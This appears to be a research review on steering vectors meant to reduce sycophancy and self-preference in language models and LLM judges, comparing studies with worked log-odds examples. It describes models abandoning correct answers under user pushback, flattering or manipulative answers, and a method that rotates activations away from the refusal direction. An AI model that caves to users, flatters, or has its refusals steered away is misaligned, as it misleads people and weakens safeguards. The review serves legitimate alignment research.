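According to Aamir and Bin Adil, one set of vectors against sycophancy preserves accuracy when the user is right. The vectors come from Kelkar and colleagues, who wanted to know whether building such a vector requires examples of sycophancy.

The researchers took ready-made vectors for three characters, Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, from a general library. ("Judge" here is a role the model plays, not a judge model.) Each vector is the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its default assistant role. They used sycophancy data only to choose the multipliers.

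The main test had 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. On average, the role vectors lowered the log-odds of the user's answer 68% as much as a purpose-built CAA vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The results differ when measured by the share of answers that matched the user's opinion.

| Vector | Gemma: change in log-odds | Gemma: change in agreement | Qwen: change in log-odds | Qwen: change in agreement |
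|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |

By this second measure, the role vectors were 103% as effective as CAA in Gemma but only 62% as effective in Qwen, which reverses the order of the two models. Random vectors of the same length also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by 0.76 on average, so part of the effect in Qwen may have little to do with the characters.

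The philosophical questions have no answer key, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the same eight true and eight false claims that Kelkar and colleagues used to test CAA. Only Qwen was tested on them. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, it stated the correct fact for all 16 claims, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so for 13, including seven of the eight true claims, and the grader could not settle the other three. The test has the same weaknesses here as it had for CAA.

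The result also depends on the grading. An earlier keyword count gave the Judge vector 14 correct replies, Skeptic 13 and CAA only 9, which made the role vectors look safer. That advantage disappeared when an AI reviewer assessed the replies. One CAA reply that had not been counted as correct in the keyword count explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Steering a few attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* provides better evidence because its figures let readers track right and wrong answers separately. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, then a simulated user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The model should keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones.

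The researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a right answer after a user's challenge from those in which it kept one. They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate away from the direction associated with giving up a right answer. The share of right answers that the model gave up fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama.

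The published percentages all fit a test set of 164 questions, so they can be converted to counts. Unsteered Gemma first answered 86 questions correctly, then abandoned 35 of those answers when challenged, leaving 51. It had 70 correct answers after the challenge, so it must have corrected 19 wrong ones. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Model | Right first answers kept | Wrong first answers corrected |
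|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 51 of 86 (59%) | 19 of 78 (24%) |
| Gemma, steered | 59 of 90 (66%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Llama, unsteered | 41 of 85 (48%) | 20 of 79 (25%) |
| Llama, steered | 63 of 84 (75%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |

Llama kept far more of its right answers with steering than without, and corrected about as many wrong ones. The vector did not simply make Llama less likely to change its answers, since that would have reduced corrections too. In Gemma, the change in the number of right answers kept was small enough to be due to chance, and more than half of the accuracy gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

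Only part of Llama's improvement is specific to the probes' directions. Adding random vectors to its attention heads produced about a third of the full effect, reducing the share of abandoned answers to 42.7%. With a system prompt telling it to stay truthful and not to agree blindly, Llama was nearly as accurate after the challenge (48.2%) as it was with steering. The prompt also raised accuracy on the first answer from 51.8% to 58.5%, while steering left it about the same.

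The location of the steering mattered. When the researchers added a probe direction to the residual stream, Llama still abandoned 44.2% of its right answers, no better than with random vectors, and Gemma abandoned 41.2%, slightly more than without steering. They also tried their best attention-head settings on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The share of right answers abandoned fell by 1 to 8 percentage points on these tests, but the researchers didn't report how many wrong answers the models corrected.

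### A test to run before steering

The weak results in the residual stream fit the negative finding of Aamir and Bin Adil, who tested whether the stream contains a direction for giving in to the user. They tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on general-knowledge questions. After each answer, a scripted user expressed doubt, claimed expertise, sounded upset or said that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 42% to 43% of cases, but corrected a wrong answer in only 13% to 14%.

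After the direction from their pilot data failed on new questions, they used a protocol designed to expose false signals:

1. They compare conversations about the same question, one in which the model gave in and one in which it didn't, so that the topic can't explain the difference.
2. They test the direction on questions that they left out entirely when computing it. Leaving out single conversations isn't enough, because several conversations about one question are nearly identical.
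3. They shuffle the labels 20 times and repeat the whole procedure, which shows what score meaningless labels would produce.
4. They run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, namely whether the prompt contains any pushback.
5. They set the pass mark in advance. The direction must rank a conversation in which the model gives in above one in which it stands firm at least 70% of the time, and must score more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

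The direction scored 0.582 in Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Shuffled labels averaged 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the score was just above the threshold of 0.574 but well below 0.70. In Llama it scored 0.548, below the threshold of 0.581. The check on pushback scored 1.000 in both models, so the method can find a direction when there is a strong one.

Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed, so they never did. Their result is about prediction, so a vector might still change the behaviour. Passing would not have proved that steering works either, since Gilg and colleagues found an accurate probe in Qwen-3.5-122B that barely changed the model's choices. To support a claim about a judge, a researcher would need to run a steering test on new items after the protocol and count the correct verdicts separately.

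The attention-head study reports that a residual-stream probe in Gemma-3 was 99.6% accurate, which seems to contradict Aamir and Bin Adil's negative result. Gemma-3-4B's larger size may explain the difference, but timing may also matter. Aamir and Bin Adil recorded activations just before the model's second answer. If the Gemma-3 probe used activations from after the model had begun to apologise, its task was much easier. Timing matters for steering that depends on a detector, because the detector has to work before the model commits to an answer.

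Searching replies for the correct answer can overstate accuracy under steering, because a model that takes back "Mars" and settles on "Venus" has still written "Mars". If they had graded this way, they would have underestimated how often the models gave in, by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

### Why a stable benchmark score is weak evidence

Developers often check a steering method by running general benchmarks. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) did this for a method that rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. The method rotates only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane, which contains the direction for refusing a request. If that part is (3, 4) and the refusal direction lies along the horizontal axis, rotating it until it points directly away from refusal gives (−5, 0), because rotation keeps its length at 5. Everything outside the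 plane also stays the same.

Vu and Nguyen tested six open models at every 10 degrees around the circle, on small, 100-question versions of six benchmarks. The scores stayed close to those of the unsteered models. The one clear exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees.

The scores were stable partly because of which activations the method changes. In these tests, Vu and Nguyen used a version that rotates an activation only if it already points toward refusal. Harmful requests tend to produce such activations, while harmless requests tend to produce activations that point away from refusal. Questions about science or arithmetic are harmless, so the method probably left many of their activations unchanged. This selectivity is useful, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how much damage a rotation does when it is applied.

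A vector that acts on every input could leave a model's accuracy on a general benchmark intact and still make it a bad judge. On MMLU, the model never chooses between its own text and someone else's, so a vector that pushes it toward the other text may not change its answers. The CAA vectors overturned about nine in ten cases of legitimate self-preference, which MMLU doesn't test.

Verdicts may also be easier to flip than facts. Suppose a model assigns log-odds of +4 to a well-known fact and +0.5 to the correct verdict on which of two similar summaries is better. Steering that lowers both by 1 reduces the probability of the fact from 0.98 to 0.95, which leaves the answer unchanged, but reduces the probability of the correct verdict from 0.62 to 0.38, which flips it.

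### Leaving the judge unsteered

Steering can also help a judge without changing its activations. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA), which steers the model being assessed. That model answers a question normally, then answers it again with a vector that promotes honesty. The judge sees both answers for comparison, but only its score for the original answer counts.

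The researchers optimise the vector on a single example. They give the model a prompt that encourages manipulation, such as an instruction to claim false expertise, and adjust the vector until an honest answer becomes likely despite the prompt.

The first test of the method used 360 questions that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had each answered once honestly and once manipulatively. It measured how often a manipulative answer received a higher manipulation score than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over nine kinds of manipulation, this rate rose from 0.893 to 0.946 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and from 0.859 to 0.929 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A second test used flattering and objective comments on 300 poems.

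Eshuijs and colleagues also divided the pairs of answers by whether the judge had ranked them correctly without help, which is the separation that most steering studies lack. Each cell in the table gives the score without and with the comparison answer. (A score below 1 for correctly ranked pairs is possible because the measure also compares answers from different pairs.)

| Judge | Task | Pairs first ranked wrongly | Pairs first ranked correctly |
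|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation | 0.485 → 0.815 | 0.930 → 0.945 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Manipulation | 0.440 → 0.808 | 0.949 → 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Manipulation | 0.492 → 0.630 | 0.980 → 0.785 |
| GPT-4.1 | Flattery | 0.500 → 0.594 | 0.974 → 0.919 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Flattery | 0.446 → 0.665 | 0.971 → 0.938 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Flattery | 0.491 → 0.818 | 0.952 → 0.890 |

On manipulation, the two stronger judges corrected many errors and did no worse on the pairs they had already ranked correctly. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, did much worse on the pairs it had ranked correctly, and its overall score fell from 0.813 to 0.730. On flattery, every judge did somewhat worse on the pairs it had already ranked correctly. For GPT-4.1, this loss outweighed the improvement because it had initially ranked only 14 of the 300 pairs incorrectly.

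Some of these changes would probably appear without any intervention. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, a second run will tend to do better on the pairs the judge got wrong and worse on those it got right. This effect inflates the gains on wrongly ranked pairs, but it also makes the stronger judges' stability on manipulation more convincing.

A poor comparison answer can mislead a judge even when nobody has changed the judge's activations. In a control experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the steered answer with a second, unsteered answer from the same model, and GPT-4.1's score over all the manipulation pairs fell from 0.846 without a comparison to 0.778. Asking the model to be objective and honest produced a better comparison answer and a score of 0.876, and the steering vector raised it to 0.911. The drop to 0.778 casts doubt on their argument that a failed vector does no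 harm here because the steered text is only a reference and leaves the original assessment intact.

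## Why one vector moves correct and biased verdicts together

A steering vector adds the same numbers to the residual stream whether the judge is about to give a correct verdict or a biased one. In the simplest model of its effect, it also adds the same amount to the log-odds of every verdict. The table shows the effect of two such shifts on four invented verdicts. Positive log-odds mean the judge chooses its own answer.

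| Verdict | Before | Shift of −1.2 | Shift of +2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, wrong | +0.8 | −0.4 (corrected) | +2.8 (still wrong) |
| Own answer, right, small margin | +1.0 | −0.2 (lost) | +3.0 |
| Own answer, right, large margin | +3.0 | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Other answer, right | −1.5 | −2.7 | +0.5 (lost) |

The shift of −1.2 corrects one verdict and makes another wrong, so three of the four are right before and after. The shift of +2.0 leaves only two right.

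Adding −1.2 to the log-odds of every verdict gives the same choices as leaving the judge unsteered and accepting its own answer only when the log-odds exceed 1.2. If this model of steering were exact, steering could never do better than a stricter cut-off, which requires only the two reply probabilities, not access to activations. Barzdukas and colleagues compared their vectors with a warning and with retraining, but not with a stricter cut-off, which would have been a natural third comparison.

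### Why a vector might shift every verdict equally

Suppose the layers after the steered one compute the log-odds as w·h + b, where h is the residual-stream vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding m·v to h gives

w·(h + m·v) + b = (w·h + b) + m(w·v)

The part in the first bracket is the original log-odds. The added part doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every item.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach the same result from probability theory. In their account, the log-odds of a behaviour are the sum of a prior tendency and the evidence in the prompt, and steering changes only the prior. Most of their tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge in the self-preference experiments. They asked whether it would say things typical of, for example, a psychopath, after showing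 it up to 128 answers given in that character. Their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of example answers, a is the strength of the vector's effect, b is the prior, and γ and α describe how evidence builds up. If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach zero, because the square root of 16 is 4. A push of a·m = +2 lowers this number to 4, and a push of −2 raises it to 36. For multipliers they had left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

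A judge's evidence is the article and the two summaries. On this account, steering against self-preference gives the judge's own summary a handicap before the comparison starts. The judge still weighs the summaries as before, but its own summary no longer wins if it is only slightly better.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages rather than the raw data, so the high correlation supports the formula for averages but doesn't show that every question shifted equally. The formula holds only within a limited range of multipliers, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as the small Phi-4-mini.

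### When a constant shift is the right repair

A constant shift can remove a constant bias without losing any correct verdicts. Suppose the judge in the opening table always adds 0.9 to the log-odds of its own answer. Without that addition, the four log-odds would be −0.1, +0.1, +2.1 and −2.4, and all four verdicts would be correct. A shift of −0.9 would therefore fix the one error and keep the three correct verdicts. Correct verdicts are lost when the shift is larger than the bias, or when the bias varies between items and the shift doesn't.

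Judging by the published averages, Llama seems to have needed only a small shift. With authorship hidden, its average preference for its own summary was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the gold judges, a gap of about 0.16 in log-odds. A shift of that size flips a self-choice only if the judge gave its own summary a probability below 0.54, yet the CAA vector flipped 87% of the deserved self-choices. With authorship disclosed, the gap was about 1.0, and the vector flipped 93%. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, but unless most of these verdicts were very close, the vectors shifted them much more than was needed to correct a constant bias.

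Aiming for a high flip rate encourages such overshooting. A constant shift that overturns 97% of biased verdicts has to exceed the margins of all those verdicts, so it also overturns every deserved self-choice whose margin is smaller than the shift. A researcher who chose the multiplier by total accuracy would often pick a smaller one, or not steer at all.

### What the contrast set puts into the vector

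How researchers build the vector can add to the problem. When every biased example is a vote for the judge's own summary and every unbiased example is a vote for the other summary, the vector captures the choice of summary along with any bias.

A better contrast would hold the judge's choice fixed. For each article, a researcher could have the judge compare its own summary once with a better rival and once with a worse one, and keep the cases in which it chose its own both times. Putting the judge's summary in the same position each time would also fix the reply token. The researcher should match the log-odds as well, since otherwise the vector may capture how confident the judge was. Averaged over many articles, the remaining difference would mostly be whether the judge's summary was actually better. A second set of pairs, in which the judge rejected its own summary both times, would cover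 cases where it wrongly rejects its own better summary.

Even a perfect contrast doesn't make a constant shift selective. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is +1 when the judge's own summary is better and −1 when it is worse, and the judge uses this coordinate to choose. Subtracting 2 moves undeserved self-choices from −1 to −3, which may correct them, but it also moves deserved ones from +1 to −1, where the undeserved ones started. A clean contrast is more useful for a detector that selects which verdicts to steer, because a detector reads the coordinate without changing it.

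### Testing the model on agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) offers a test because its two groups of claims started from similar rates of agreement. The table shows the shift that explains the fall in agreement on sycophantic topics, and the result of applying the same shift to correct facts.

| | Sycophantic topics | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before steering | 93.2% | 95.7% |
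| Log-odds before steering | +2.62 | +3.10 |
| Agreement predicted by a shift of −4.78 | 10% | 16% |
| Agreement observed | 10% | 82% |
| Shift that fits the observation | −4.78 | −1.59 |

The constant shift fails badly. Agreement with facts moved only about a third as far in log-odds as sycophantic agreement did. (If the published falls are percentage points instead of proportions, the prediction for facts is 7% and the observed figure is 81%, so the conclusion is the same.)

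But these are averages over several claims, which may have started at very different levels of agreement. Suppose the model agreed with four facts 99.99% of the time and with a fifth 79% of the time, for an average of about 96%. A shift of −4.78 would leave the first four at about 99% and take the fifth to 3%, for an average of 80%, almost exactly what Buchan observed. Twenty replies per claim are too few to distinguish 99.99% agreement from 97%, so the averages alone can't rule out a constant shift.

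One of the 12 new topics, whether zoos are ethical, avoids this difficulty because its agreement rates are far enough from 100% to convert into log-odds. The model agreed with the two opposing claims 73% and 87% of the time. A shift of −4.78 would reduce these rates to about 2% and 5%, or roughly one agreement in 30 replies, but agreement fell by 24%, which leaves 17 or 18 in 30. Buchan suggests that training gave the model a stable view of zoos that only looks like sycophancy. Whatever the reason, these claims started with log-odds closer to zero than the average sycophantic claim and moved much less, so the shift must vary between items.

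### Measuring the shift on each question

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured the change in log-odds for each question in 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's personality and behaviour. Braun chose these sets because *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had found that steering the older Llama-2-7B-Chat worked well on some sets and poorly on others. For each set, Braun built a CAA vector from 250 questions and normally tested it on 500 others.

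One measure is the share of "anti-steerable" questions, on which the vector moves the log-odds the wrong way. If the vector shifted the log-odds equally on every question, this share would be 0% or 100%. Earlier studies found that vectors that worked as intended on average had little effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others.

Two properties of the activations predicted how well a set could be steered. One was how closely the difference vectors from individual pairs of examples agreed in direction. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4) also average to (3, 0), but their cosines with it are only 0.60. Both sets give the same steering vector, so it is impossible to tell from the vector alone that it represents the second set much less well.

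The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separates the two groups of examples, measured as the distance between their means divided by their spread. If the groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random example from the higher group will outscore one from the lower group 92% of the time when this ratio is 2, but only 64% of the time when it is 0.5. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a paper version of this work, concludes that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour by a coherent direction.

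Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. So rewording the prompts used to build the self-preference vectors would probably not have solved those vectors' problems. Both of Braun's predictors can be calculated before steering, so a developer could use them to see early that a judge may be hard to steer.

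Steering can also change the strength of a preference without reversing it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied phrases such as "men and women", which are grammatical in either order. They steered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in eight languages. The vector raised the probability of less preferred orders and lowered that of preferred ones, while near-certain preferences barely changed.

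In log-odds, this flattening is closer to multiplying by a number below 1 than to adding a constant. Halving the log-odds of the four invented verdicts gives +0.4, +0.5, +1.5 and −0.75. Every verdict stays the same, so this kind of flattening neither corrects nor creates errors.

The result is weaker evidence against a constant shift than it seems, because Yang and colleagues built their vector from the strength of each preference, regardless of its direction. Some of the flattening may also come from general disruption. The flattening was clearest with large positive multipliers, but in their "men and women" example, negative multipliers weakened the preference too. If the vector only controlled strength, one sign should have made the preference stronger.

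### What could make the shift uneven

The model may represent different kinds of agreement or self-preference along several directions, which is the explanation Barzdukas and colleagues favour for self-preference. But Buchan's vector overlapped almost equally with the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement, so separate directions alone don't explain why one kind of agreement fell so much further than the other.

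Buchan also suggests that the vector may overlap with directions that make the model refuse requests, in which case some of the lost factual agreement would be partial refusal. There is reason for caution, because in the models Ong and colleagues studied, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. Reading the steered replies for signs of refusal would be a more direct check.

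Another explanation is that some of the model's answers are more stable than others. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides of a topic may be a sign of shallow agreement. The results under different prompts support this. When the prompt did not tell the model to act as a friend, sycophantic agreement almost disappeared, while agreement with facts stayed at 100%. An answer that depends on one sentence of the prompt is probably easy to steer.

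Firmness could also explain why the vector lowered agreement with facts more when the prompt gave the model no role. With a multiplier of 1, sycophantic agreement in the casual chats fell from 93% to 41%, a shift of about −3 in log-odds. That shift would reduce 99.9% agreement to about 98%, and 98% agreement to about 72%. Buchan observed 97% for facts in the casual chats and 70% with no role. The same shift would fit both results if the model agreed slightly less firmly when it had no role, and about 30 replies per prompt are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 98%. Recording the log-odds of "yes" against "no" before steering would test this. But firmness in this sense can't explain the results for the zoo claims, whose starting log-odds were low.

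A further explanation is that steering stops working properly once it pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces. Xu and colleagues express this as

log-odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

where β depends on the item, a is the strength of the vector's effect and b is a constant. D(m), which they call validity, is close to 1 while the activations stay near their normal range and falls towards 0 as they leave it. For small multipliers, the formula reduces to a constant shift.

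In an invented example of the effect at larger multipliers, a = −1.2, b = 0, and validity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the multiplier rises from 1 to 2 to 4.

| Log-odds at the start | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | +1.44 | +0.30 | −0.36 |
| +1.0 | −0.16 | −0.70 | −0.76 |

As validity falls, both items approach b, so the preferences fade together. The item that started at +3.0 moves 3.36, while the other moves 1.76. Falling validity therefore shifts firmly held answers more, but Buchan's facts shifted less. It could explain that result only if validity fell faster for opinions than for facts. The replies in that study also remained mostly coherent below a multiplier of 4, which suggests that the activations hadn't strayed very far.

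Xu and colleagues' formula closely matches the curves they measured, explaining 93% to 99% of the variation in preference for steering vectors. This fit supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the formula has nine adjustable constants if each sign of the multiplier gets its own decay curve. The formula also describes how an average preference changes with the multiplier, not why two items respond differently to the same multiplier.

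### One direction, four tasks

The model may also process a direction nonlinearly, so that adding a larger multiple of the vector has a different kind of effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) provides the strongest demonstration. The hypothesis is that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts. In a common version, a longer vector means more of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

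Hewitt used gradient descent to find one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, at four multipliers. At each multiplier, the vector steered the model only toward the task assigned to that multiplier. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward its own task, but their sum steered the model toward an unrelated third task.

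A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Neural networks contain many units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Three of them can be combined as

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

Suppose a combination of units computes f(x), where x is how far steering has moved the activation along one direction, and f is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1, and 0 again at x = 2 and beyond. A behaviour that depends on f appears at a moderate push and disappears at a stronger one. Four such combinations, placed at different points along the line, would give four behaviours from one direction. Adding two vectors can also trigger a behaviour that neither triggers alone. If x and y are the distances moved along each vector, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1.5) outputs zero when one of them is 1 and the other is 0, but becomes active when both are 1.

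Hewitt searched for these vectors, and vectors built from averages of activations might behave more simply. But Hewitt argues that such averages aren't obviously more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better. For example, Xu and colleagues found that, on questions about psychopathic traits, an averaged vector raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of in-character answers from 50% to only 53%, while their optimised vectors raised it to at least 97%.

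The demonstration shows what a model's later layers can do with a direction, but not how often they do it with vectors built for another purpose. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. Bigelow and colleagues' good fit suggests that many directions do within a limited range, at least on average.

A vector's name is therefore not evidence of what it does to a judge. A vector that reduces self-preference at a multiplier of 0.1 could do something else at 0.5, so developers need to count corrected and lost verdicts separately at each multiplier. A developer who combines a vector against self-preference with one against sycophancy would have to test them together.

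Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested the link between directions and concepts more systematically, across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler features, to check whether each steering vector contained the feature for its own concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than chance. Some of these failures may come from the autoencoder, since the test relies on it having a correctly labelled feature for each concept. But the result fits Hewitt's warning that a vector can produce a behaviour without representing the concept.

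### The cases side by side

The main experiments differ in what they steered, where they added the vector and how much they reveal about correct answers.

| Study | Choice or behaviour steered | Where | Correct answers checked separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's group | Own summary or GPT-3.5's | Residual stream, layer 12 | No; there was no gold label |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Own summary or GPT-3.5's | Residual stream, around layer 14 | Yes, except for unrecognised merit; heavy losses |
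| Buchan | Agreement with the user | Residual stream, layer 8 | Yes, on six facts; moderate losses |
| Gilg and colleagues | Which of two tasks to do | Words of both tasks, layer 23 | No; most pairs had no correct choice |
| Ong and colleagues | About 50 behaviours, one at a time | One middle layer, every token | No; the scores measured behaviour |
| Siddique and colleagues | Stereotyped answers | Layers 13 and 14 | No; only total accuracy, which rose |
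| *FairSteer* | Biased answers, when detected | Only on flagged questions | No; only total accuracy, which rose |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* | Giving up an answer when challenged | Selected attention heads | Yes; Llama kept more right answers |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Honesty of the model under assessment | Outside the judge | Yes; gains for strong judges on manipulation, some losses elsewhere |

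The two studies that added a constant vector to the residual stream and counted correct answers separately both found losses. The attention-head study found none, but it used other models and a different behaviour, so the table alone can't show that the steering location made the difference. That study's own comparison is better evidence, because it steered the same model on the same questions at both sites and got much weaker results from the residual stream. No study in the table steered a judge's attention heads against self-preference, which would test whether the advantage carries over to verdicts.
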